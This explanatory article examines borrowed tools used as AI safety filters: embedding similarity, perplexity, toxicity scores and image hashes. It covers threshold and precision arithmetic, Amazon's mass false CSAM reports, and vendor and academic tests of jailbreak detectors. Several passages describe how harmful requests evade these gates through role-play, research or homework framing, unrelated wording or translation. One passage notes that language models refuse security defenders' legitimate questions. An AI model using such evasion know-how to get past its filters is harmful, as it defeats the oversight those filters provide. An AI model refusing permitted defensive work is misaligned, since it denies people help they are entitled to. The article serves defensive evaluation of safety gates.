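# Reusing General-Purpose Similarity and Detection Tools as AI Safety Filters

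## What a safety gate does, and what the borrowed tools were built to do

A safety gate is an automatic check on material that goes into or comes out of an AI system. It lets an item through, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. Some developers train a gate on examples of the harm they want to stop. Others use a *borrowed tool*, meaning one built for another job, such as a search engine's measure of how alike two texts are, a statistic for grading language models, a service that scores rude comments, or a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Borrowed tools appeal to developers mostly because they are cheap, fast and often already installed, but none of them measures danger.

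A company that runs a chemistry chatbot for secondary-school pupils must stop it from helping anyone make a poison or an explosive. Its developer already has two tools. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that the chatbot can find the textbook pages closest in meaning. A toxicity service screens the pupils' discussion forum. The developer could turn both into safety gates in less than a day. For the first, the developer would write down thirty requests that the chatbot must refuse, embed them, and block any new question whose embedding is close to one of theirs. The second would send every question to the toxicity service and block those with high scores.

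Then three messages arrive. One pupil asks which cleaning products must never be mixed, and the similarity gate blocks the question, probably because it is close to a forbidden request about toxic gas. Another pupil swears at length about a failed titration, which raises the toxicity score enough to block the message. An adult politely asks for something dangerous, phrasing it like a homework question and using words unlike any of the thirty examples. Both scores stay low, so the only request that should have been blocked gets through.

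API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* documents a filter in a commercial gateway that passes requests to AI models. The customer supplies example texts, and the filter blocks traffic close to them in meaning. It uses the same embedding mechanism that the gateway uses to choose which model should handle a request, "but for a different purpose".

### Where a gate sits and how it decides

A developer can put a gate in four places. A gate on training data removes documents before a model learns from them. A prompt gate checks what the user types before the model answers, and an output gate checks the answer before the user reads it. An upload gate checks the files and images users send. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company screens both inputs and outputs, and for its video generator Sora 2 it evaluates the output step by step to block unsafe material in real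 time.

How much harm a gate's mistake does depends on where the gate sits. Nobody is likely to notice if it wrongly drops one document from a training set of millions, but wrongly blocking a prompt leaves a user without an answer. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a safety filter to a local language setting, reports from its own deployment that false alarms substantially degrade the user's experience and add to maintenance costs.

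Wherever the gate sits, the tool gives an item x a score s(x), and the gate acts if s(x) is above a *threshold* τ. The tool's maker supplies the score but often leaves the threshold to the developer. API7's gateway, for example, has no default threshold, though its sample configuration uses 0.47. API7 warns that a similarity score is meaningful only in relation to the embedding model that produced it. A developer who switches to a newer embedding model but keeps the old threshold therefore changes which items the gate acts on, possibly without knowing it. Some filters output a label instead of a score. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* recovers a score from the probability that such a model assigns to its first token.

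Developers often choose τ by scoring a set of harmless prompts. They decide what share α of these prompts they are willing to flag, then set τ at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, τ is set so that ten of them score above it.

The threshold is then only as good as the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The team set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts in a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied them to prompts that real people had typed to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless real prompts, depending on the language model it was attached to. The calibration sample held only 200 prompts, so some deviation from 5% was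 expected, but the team estimated that chance could explain a rate of only about 9%.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

A safety gate can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one, and the table below counts these mistakes separately. Its rates come from NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a prompt gate that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text). At its default threshold, the gate caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's test data and flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. Suppose the gate checks 100,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful, a share assumed here for easy arithmetic.

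| | Gate flags | Gate lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 7,366 | 91,634 | 99,000 |
| All prompts | 7,678 | 92,322 | 100,000 |

The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items the gate flags, here 312 of 1,000, or 31%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags, here 7,366 of 99,000, or 7.4%. The *base rate* is the share of all items the gate checks that are harmful, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 312 of 7,678, or about 4%. A reviewer reading every flagged prompt would see about 24 harmless ones for each harmful one.

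Unlike the detection rate and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the base rate. If half of the 100,000 prompts had been harmful, as in many test sets, the same gate at the same threshold would have had a precision of 81%. Accuracy is not a useful measure either, because the gate handles 91.9% of the prompts in the table correctly, while letting every prompt through would handle 99% correctly.

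### How a high AUC can hide a weak gate

All of these rates are measured at a single threshold. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold goes from strict to lax.

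The AUC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. A service with real users cannot block a third of its harmless traffic. If it can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, only the first hundredth of the curve's width is relevant. A tool that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything from 1% up has an AUC of 0.99, but it is useless as a gate for a service that needs a rate below 1%.

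Real detectors come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on a family of jailbreaks that add an odd-looking string to the end of a request. On the model Llama-2, the AUC was 0.942, yet at a false-positive rate of 5.4% the detector caught only 11.4% of the attacks, because most of their scores fell just below the threshold. At 7.6% it caught all of them. Across twelve families of jailbreak, the detector with the highest average AUC, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% on average, on any of the four language models tested. All of the attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against the detectors.

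Finished safety classifiers can also have similar AUCs but very different detection rates. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares several public classifiers on one set of prompts. Google's ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.939 and detected 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had an AUC of 0.998 and detected 99.6%. Their AUCs differ by only 0.06, but ShieldGemma missed about seven in ten harmful prompts and WildGuard missed almost none. The prompts were single, clean and in English, so the results probably overstate how well both classifiers would perform in use. A buyer should ask for the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, and whose harmless traffic was used to set that rate.

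### What the four tools measure

Embeddings come from search. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes them as a measure of "the relatedness of text strings" and lists search, clustering, recommendation and classification among their uses, though its worked example of classification sorts food reviews into good and bad. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. A safety gate has to determine whether an answer would help someone do harm, but a question about treating a poisoning is closely related to a question about causing one.

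Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* calls it one of the most common metrics for evaluating language models. A perplexity gate instead applies the score to prompts, on the theory that strange prompts are attacks. But perplexity doesn't measure a prompt's purpose, and a dangerous request in good English scores low. NVIDIA also warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

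Toxicity classifiers were first built for comment sections. The best known is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Coral, whose comment software serves news organisations, used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. A chatbot's gate must filter requests by what they would lead to, however polite or rude they are. Even for comments, Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised early users against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Users will also have to replace Perspective soon, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.

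Hash matching was built to save platforms from judging the same picture twice. Once people at a platform have identified an image as child abuse material or terrorist propaganda, for example, software computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) explains that Facebook released its hashing tool PDQ so that companies could find identical and nearly identical copies and share hashes with one another. A match links an upload to a known item, but a safety gate on an image generator has to judge newly created pictures.

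### Why the substitutes fail

Resemblance to bad examples, improbability, rudeness and an exact match with a known item are each correlated with danger, which is why borrowed tools work at all and often look good in demonstrations. But these correlations can stop holding, and a tool's score doesn't show when they do.

An embedding space can place harmless and harmful requests close together by accident. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) searched for the harmless spoken questions closest to harmful requests in an audio model's embedding space. A question about the polio vaccine was close to instructions for hacking, and one about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, was close to advice on insider trading. Some harmless recordings were at a distance of zero from harmful ones. Text-to-speech software had produced both, and the embeddings had captured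 the synthetic voice. This is an extreme case, since text embeddings contain no voice, but a developer who looked only at the distances could not have told that they reflected the voice rather than the content.

Test data can also contain correlations that don't exist outside it. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a widely used collection, ended in a full stop, while the harmless prompts from another standard collection almost never did. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before going further, but a developer who tested a borrowed tool on the same collections without that step could easily conclude that it recognises harmful prompts when it may only be detecting full stops.

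People also break the correlation on purpose. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes an embedding-based prompt filter, found that a harmful request framed as research or teaching moves away from the harmful cluster and into the region between harmful and harmless prompts. The framing changes the request's score but not what the user is asking for.

### Purpose-built filters and LLM judges

A *purpose-built filter* is a classifier trained on examples of the harm that a gate is meant to stop. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, people write a policy, collect thousands of examples that are safe or unsafe under it, and train a classifier to separate them. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the labels. These filters can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but examples are slow and expensive to gather, and changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

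Since Meta's Llama Guard in 2023, many developers have built such filters by fine-tuning a whole language model, which *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls the dominant approach. Some filters are smaller, such as *Reflex-Guard*, which trains a simple statistical classifier on top of general-purpose embeddings. At its default threshold, it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. Although its embeddings are borrowed, it counts as purpose-built because its makers trained it on harmful and harmless prompts instead of relying on raw distance. A purpose-built filter still measures a stand-in for danger, which is likeness to whatever its makers labelled. That is usually closer to danger than rudeness or improbability is, but ShieldGemma's 30.4% shows that it may still not be close enough.

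An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer asks, in plain words, whether an item is harmful. It needs no training examples, and the developer can change the rules by rewriting the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is between the two approaches. It is a language model fine-tuned to apply any written policy the developer supplies with each item.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with general models on a hard internal test, where a model scores only if it labels an item correctly under several policies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general model GPT-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot prompts, GPT-5-thinking did slightly better. These are 2025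 models, and current ones may well do better. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard when it works from the policy alone.

For a gate, judges are also slow and need a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which material the reasoning model examines.

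## Working out how many false alarms a gate can bear

A gate can flag a tiny share of harmless items and still bury the harmful ones, because harmless items make up almost all of the traffic. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose a chatbot service receives 10 million prompts a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A gate with a 90% detection rate catches 900 of the harmful prompts. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99,990 harmless ones, so its precision is 900 / 100,890, or 0.9%. In the table, the false-positive rate falls and everything else stays fixed.

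| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47.4% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90.0% |

Better detection would hardly help, since even a gate that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 1.0%. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that any given item is harmful, multiplied by TPR/FPR. At 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, that ratio is 90, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of 1 to 111. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 9,999, so a gate with 90% detection would need a false-positive rate of 0.009%. Researchers often compare safety classifiers at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is more than a hundred times too high for this service.

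Developers rarely know the base rate of harmful prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, precision would be 8.3% if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful and 0.09% if 1 in 100,000 were, but the number of false alarms would be close to 100,000 a day in both cases. A developer can therefore estimate the workload from traffic and the false-positive rate without knowing the base rate.

### Starting from the number of reviewers

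It is often more useful to run the sum backwards. If a service receives N items a day and its staff can review R of them, the gate may flag at most R items, so

FPR ≤ (R/N − TPR × π) / (1 − π)

Suppose the service employs 20 reviewers and each can check 500 prompts a day. Together they can check 10,000 flagged prompts, of which 900 will be harmful. That leaves room for 9,100 false alarms among 9,999,000 harmless prompts, a maximum false-positive rate of 0.091%. At a rate of 1%, the service would need about 200 reviewers. With two reviewers, the maximum falls to 0.001%. With one, no rate is workable, because the 900 harmful prompts alone exceed the 500 that person can check. The service would then have to catch fewer harmful prompts or leave some alarms unread.

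A developer should aim well below the limit. On real prompts, the jailbreak detector MTK had up to five times the false-positive rate it was tuned for. If this gate's false alarms grew by the same factor, about 50,000 prompts a day would reach reviewers who can read 10,000. Confirming a rate as low as 0.091% also requires a very large test set of harmless prompts.

When a gate blocks prompts without review, the acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many wrongful blocks users will tolerate. If errors fall at random, someone who sends 20 prompts a day through a gate with a 1% false-positive rate has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Keeping wrongful blocks to about one per user per year would require a rate of 0.014%. In practice, a toxicologist will have far more prompts wrongly blocked than a poet, and some gates make more mistakes with certain groups of speakers.

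### How Amazon filed a million false reports

Amazon's checks on its training data in 2025 are a large, real example of this arithmetic. Before training models on public web data, the company used hash matching to scan the data for known child abuse material. It removed every hit and reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that makes such reports available to police.

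Amazon (2026) reported 1,098,047 hits for the year in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%. The other 1,093,671 were false alarms, about 250 for each real hit.

The false-positive rate is harder to work out, because Amazon says only that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. The table shows the rate for several assumed totals.

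| Items scanned (assumed) | Implied false-positive rate | One false hit per | One confirmed hit per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.055% | 1,800 items | 460,000 items |
| 5 billion | 0.022% | 4,600 items | 1.1 million items |
| 10 billion | 0.011% | 9,100 items | 2.3 million items |
| 50 billion | 0.002% | 46,000 items | 11 million items |

Even the highest of these rates is 18 times lower than 1% and would count as excellent by the usual standards for a safety gate. Precision was poor because confirmed abuse material was so rare. At Amazon's threshold, abuse material would have had to be about 250 times more common for half of the hits to be real.

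These figures are rough. Amazon hasn't said how many of the pieces were images or videos, and if many were text, the rate per picture was higher. If the scan missed some of the material, the last column also understates how common it was.

Amazon had chosen a scanning threshold that it expected to produce many false hits. In a Bloomberg investigation published on 29 January 2026, which also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a company spokesperson said, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning". The purpose was to avoid missing anything, and such a threshold is reasonable for a gate that only removes material from training data. But Amazon also used it for reporting, and sent each hit to NCMEC before anyone had looked at it.

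### Reports that nobody could act on

The reports would have been of little use even if every hit had been real. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives the reports, told Bloomberg that they contained almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC could not trace the material or try to have it removed. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) reported that police could act on none of the 1.1 million reports.

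Amazon defended itself in a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026). It said it had warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information for actionable reports, because the scanned data came from third parties. It said it used a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others. But according to NCMEC's account, as relayed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative said the company had intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user.

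By 22 April, Amazon had given NCMEC the missing web addresses it could find for confirmed items. With an address, NCMEC can ask the site's host to take the material down. Removal took an average of 2.6 days after such a notice in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Some of the 4,376 real items may have stayed online for months longer than necessary.

Amazon's 2024 warning also seems to have covered only the missing details. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn, who studies AI and child abuse material at Stanford, writes that NCMEC complained of learning about the false positives only in January 2026, about a week before she added its reply to her letter. NCMEC told her that the reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. Without either, NCMEC could not check a match itself.

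### How the public misread the figures

By then the reports had distorted public debate. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper ran a correction a day later saying the figure also included attempts to create such images. The correction was also wrong, because Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports and none of those concerned AI-generated material.

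NCMEC's reporting form had contributed to the confusion. It had one checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different things, including a user's attempt to generate abuse images and an old photograph found in training data. Companies could explain why they had ticked it in a free-text field, but they didn't have to. Pfefferkorn notes that the claim about AI-generated material appeared even in the press release for a Senate bill.

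Bloomberg's investigation corrected that mistake but could itself be misread. Pfefferkorn first took it to mean that all 380,000 reports were matches to real, known abuse images, then added a day later that many probably showed no abuse. If precision was the same in the first half of the year as over the whole year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports were real matches.

Amazon's false alarms first exaggerated a real increase in AI-related reports and then made it easy to dismiss. Techdirt and Pfefferkorn both took too much comfort in how few reports of AI-generated material there seemed to be. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) separated Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the year's other AI-related reports, which totaled at least 330,000, several times the 2024 figure. These included more than 30,000 about users who had uploaded images and written prompts to try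 to generate abuse material, and more than 145,000 about users who had altered abuse files with AI tools. Another 133,000 were too vague to show what part AI had played.

### What Amazon changed and what it has not disclosed

Amazon retracted all 1,093,671 false reports. It says the filters it added to the scan "substantially reduce" the false-positive rate, but it has published no new rate. Human review is a more important change. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC told Grassley in August 2026 that people at Amazon now confirm hits from the public web before the company reports them, and that the reports include the source address, the file and its name.

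Amazon already worked this way in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos. The service matches customers' uploads against known material using Safer, a tool from the child-protection non-profit Thorn, and human reviewers verify each match before Amazon reports it. In 2025, the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. That is nearly five times the number of items confirmed from the web scan, which produced about fifty times as many reports.

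The comparison shows that a human check can protect the people who receive reports from the tool's errors. It doesn't show that Safer is the better matching tool. Amazon gives no figure for the matches that its reviewers rejected, so Safer's precision before review is unknown. The base rate may also be very different in private photo storage.

Outsiders can't work out exactly what went wrong with the web scan, because Amazon has not disclosed:

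- which hashing method it used, beyond saying that it did not use Thorn's technology
- how close a match had to be to count as a hit
- which lists of known material it searched
- how many items it scanned
- how much known material it missed

Amazon accepted 250 false hits for each real one so that it would miss less, but it has published nothing to show how much less it missed. That information matters most for judging the loose threshold, because a stricter setting might have found nearly all of the 4,376 items or only half of them.

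### Who pays for a false alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the gate does next, and often it falls on someone other than the gate's operator.

| What happens to a flagged item | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks it | The user | A missing answer and time spent rewording |
| A person reviews it | The operator, and the user who waits | Staff time, delay and some loss of privacy |
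| The operator reports it | The clearinghouse, the police and anyone the report names | Investigators' time and possible suspicion of a crime |
| The operator discards it from training data | Almost nobody | One item fewer among billions |

An operator that blocks or reviews too much usually notices, because users complain and the wage bill rises. It gets much weaker feedback when it reports too much, because unnecessary reports burden others. Missing an item, however, can bring penalties and damage the company's reputation. As Techdirt points out, this encourages companies to report too much.

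Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) reports complaints from officers in a US child-protection task force that Meta's automated tools were swamping them with "junk" tips, many of them useless for building a case. According to a document from the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, NCMEC passed 205,728 reports to the German federal police, who judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law. Officers still had to sort through the rest, though not all of those were false matches, since a picture can be worth reporting in one country and legal in another. heise online's *Sexual abuse*, which dates these figures to 2024, adds that the federal police eventually sent about 16,000 cases on to state authorities.

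Skipping human review can also delay real cases. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* explains that US police and NCMEC need a warrant to open a report if nobody at the company has looked at the content. Getting one can take days or weeks.

Amazon's false reports contained no information about suspects, so they can't have led police to an innocent person. A false report from a photo storage service could, because the file belongs to someone's account. An operator that accuses people based on an automated match needs both a strict threshold and a human check.

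Discarding training data is the clearest case for a loose threshold. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful item through and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. Acting on an item that has probability p of being harmful is worthwhile if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

At Amazon's precision of 0.4%, discarding flagged files was worthwhile on average if training on one abuse image would do more than 250 times as much harm as losing one harmless file. That is easy to accept, because training on such images can make a model better at producing new ones and keeps pictures of real victims in circulation longer. Even if Amazon scanned only 2 billion items, it lost 0.055% of them to false hits. The loss could matter more if the false hits were concentrated in one kind of picture, such as innocent family photographs, because the model would then train on too few of them.

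However, an average can make a loose threshold look better than it is. If a stricter setting had found 4,000 of the real items with 50,000 false hits, loosening it to Amazon's setting would have added 376 real items and 1,043,671 false hits, or nearly 2,800 false hits for each extra real item. Discarding flagged items might still be worthwhile at that rate, but reporting them without review would not be. An operator choosing between two thresholds should compare the real and false hits among the extra items that the looser one flags.

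The same scan can serve both purposes if discarding and reporting follow different rules. Amazon could have discarded every hit at its loose threshold and reported only those that a person had confirmed. Its 1,098,047 hits came to about 3,000 a day, which six reviewers could have checked at the rate assumed earlier for prompts, 500 items a day each. Reviewing suspected abuse images is much harsher work than reading prompts, so a humane schedule would need more people, but probably still a small team by Amazon's standards. Amazon did eventually review the hits, after it had reported them.

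## Blocking text or images that resemble known bad examples

An embedding gate blocks anything that comes close enough to an example of what the developer wants to stop. The developer collects bad examples, computes an embedding for each and stores the results. When a new item arrives, the gate embeds it with the same model, computes its cosine similarity to every stored example and keeps the highest value. It blocks the item if that value reaches the threshold. For embeddings scaled to length one, the score is

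s(x) = max { f(x) · c : c in C }

where f(x) is the new item's embedding, C is the set of stored embeddings, and f(x) · c is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

API7 sells a gate of this kind, and WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* documents another. API7's gateway keeps the embeddings of the examples in memory, so checking a request normally takes one call to the embedding model. By default it scores up to eight user messages separately, newest first, because a short attack inside a long, ordinary conversation would hardly change the embedding of the whole. It doesn't check older messages. To score an output, the gate needs the complete answer, so the user waits until the model has finished writing.

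This example returns to the school chemistry chatbot, using invented embeddings of three numbers instead of the usual thousand or so. The developer stores the embeddings of two requests for a toxic gas, A = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and sets the threshold at 0.75. The chatbot then receives four questions.

| Question | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Highest | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
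| Request A in other words | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | Blocks |
| Which cleaning products must never be mixed? | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.77 | Blocks |
| A dangerous request disguised as homework | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Lets through |
| What is the boiling point of ethanol? | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 | Lets through |

The question about cleaning products has a similarity to A of 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.77. No threshold sorts all four questions correctly, because this harmless question scores higher than the disguised request. Any threshold that blocks the request also blocks the harmless question.

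### Topic counts for more than intent

Real embeddings have the same problem. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a test the company ran on five embedding models on 1 September 2026. The company wrote short lists of forbidden examples for five policies, on weapons, drugs, jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of competitors. It then scored 75 English texts that the gate should block and 40 harmless ones, including 25 on related topics. On four of the models, between 44% and 57% of the texts that should be blocked scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless text on a related topic. On the fifth, Google's gemini-embedding-001, only 12% did. This comparison is harsh because a single odd harmless text can set the highest score.

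API7 also set each model's threshold to the lowest value that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless texts, and counted how many attacks of each kind the gate caught.

| | gemini-embedding-001 | text-embedding-3-large | qwen3-embedding-8b | text-embedding-3-small | bge-m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Close rewording caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
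| Freer rewrite caught | 93% | 67% | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Role-play caught | 87% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Indirect approach caught | 93% | 67% | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| Same goal in unrelated words caught | 73% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 13% |

Each percentage covers only 15 texts, so one text changes it by about seven points, but the pattern is still clear. All five models recognised close rewordings, and four of them missed most attacks with the same goal but unrelated wording. API7 sells this gate, so it had no reason to understate its performance. Gemini's results suggest that the choice of embedding model can matter a great deal, though 40 harmless texts are far too few to show how it would perform at the false-positive rates a busy service needs.

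False alarms are likely to most affect people who work to prevent harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) points out that a security analyst's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart closely resembles an attacker's request for the same technique. The study examined refusals by language models, not embedding gates, but a classifier given only a prompt's embedding could predict those refusals with an AUC of 0.827. A classifier given keywords managed 0.572, close to guessing. The refused prompts clustered together in the embedding space, and defenders' questions were among them.

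Negation allows a cleaner test, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. For pairs rated very dissimilar, the embeddings put the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases, which is reasonable because the negation at least shares its topic. But the negation was also closer in about 23% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent. One model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Advice to mix two chemicals and a warning never to mix them could easily be just as close together.

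### What a cosine similarity means

The meaning of a similarity score such as 0.8 depends on how the embeddings were trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple kind of recommendation model, which gives each user and each film an embedding and predicts how much the user will like the film from the product f · c of the two.

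Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. Doubling the first number for both films and halving it for the user gives (2, 1) and (2, −1) for the films and (0.5, 1) for the user. The predictions are still 2 and 0, but the similarity is now 0.6. With a factor of ten instead of two, it is 0.98. One common training method leaves this factor arbitrary, so two equally good models can give completely different results for which films are alike. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found that every film had a similarity of zero to every other.

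Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, and under another common training method the similarities are unique. They expect similar or worse problems in deep models but did not test any. Many text-embedding models are also less prone to the problem because their developers train them directly on cosine similarity, one of the remedies they propose. The proof therefore doesn't show that a text gate's scores are arbitrary, but it does mean that a developer has to test each model to learn how to interpret its scores.

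### Why a threshold does not carry over to another embedding model

API7's test shows how much similarity scores differ between embedding models. The highest score for a harmless text on an unrelated topic was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 would have blocked none of the harmless texts with the OpenAI model and 55% of them with the Google model. Some models' scores also fall within a narrow range. Cao found that the E5 family of embedding models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2. Such a model may still rank pairs well, but a threshold of 0.6 would flag nearly everything.

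Even so, before version 1.0, API7's own gateway used a universal default threshold of 0.75 if the customer had not set one. In the 2026 test, the median English attack scored below 0.75 on all five models, so a gate with that default would have missed at least half of the English attacks whichever model it used.

Similarity scores can also depend on the language of the traffic. When API7 compared Chinese attacks with an English list, the median score on text-embedding-3-large fell from 0.487 to 0.378, below that model's threshold of 0.43. On bge-m3 it hardly changed. Writing the list in Chinese recovered most or all of the loss, but the gateway doesn't warn operators when users switch to a language the list doesn't cover.

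A threshold that is set too high can be hard to notice, because the gate blocks nothing and its log looks the same as in a week without attacks. API7's gateway therefore records the score, the threshold and the name of the embedding model for every request it screens, including those it allows. An operator can run the gate in a monitoring mode first and choose the threshold from those scores. The operator can also test the gate by sending it an exact copy of a stored example, which should score about 1.0. In earlier versions of API7's product, some gates with an empty setting screened no traffic while the dashboard showed them as active.

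### A codebook of 13,811 jailbreaks

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test to see whether a fixed list of English attacks could also stop attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset called prompt-injection-safety and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They kept only prompts that at least one of two purpose-built filters also judged unsafe. The remaining 13,811 formed the stored list, which they call the *codebook*.

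The team tested the codebook with three embedding models (BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3) on four sets of prompts:

- prompt-injection-safety, the dataset from which the codebook itself came
- Safe-Guard, which consists mostly of attacks that follow familiar templates
- JailbreakBench, 200 prompts covering varied harmful and harmless requests
- Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's broad collection of safe and unsafe content

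Two machine-translation systems produced the versions in other languages. The team also put the gate in front of three language models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5) and counted how many attacks still succeeded. In the table, the AUC and detection rates are for BGE-M3 in English, and the reduction in successful attacks is averaged over all languages and target models. The last column gives the false-positive rate that best fits each reduction, inferred from other figures in the study.

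| Test set | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Cut in successful attacks | False-positive rate that fits the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.829 | 25.6% | 96.2% | About 80% in English |
| Safe-Guard | 0.993 | 91.9% | 50.0% | Below 2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% | 43.7% | 32–46% in translation |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% | 18.6% | 7–12% |

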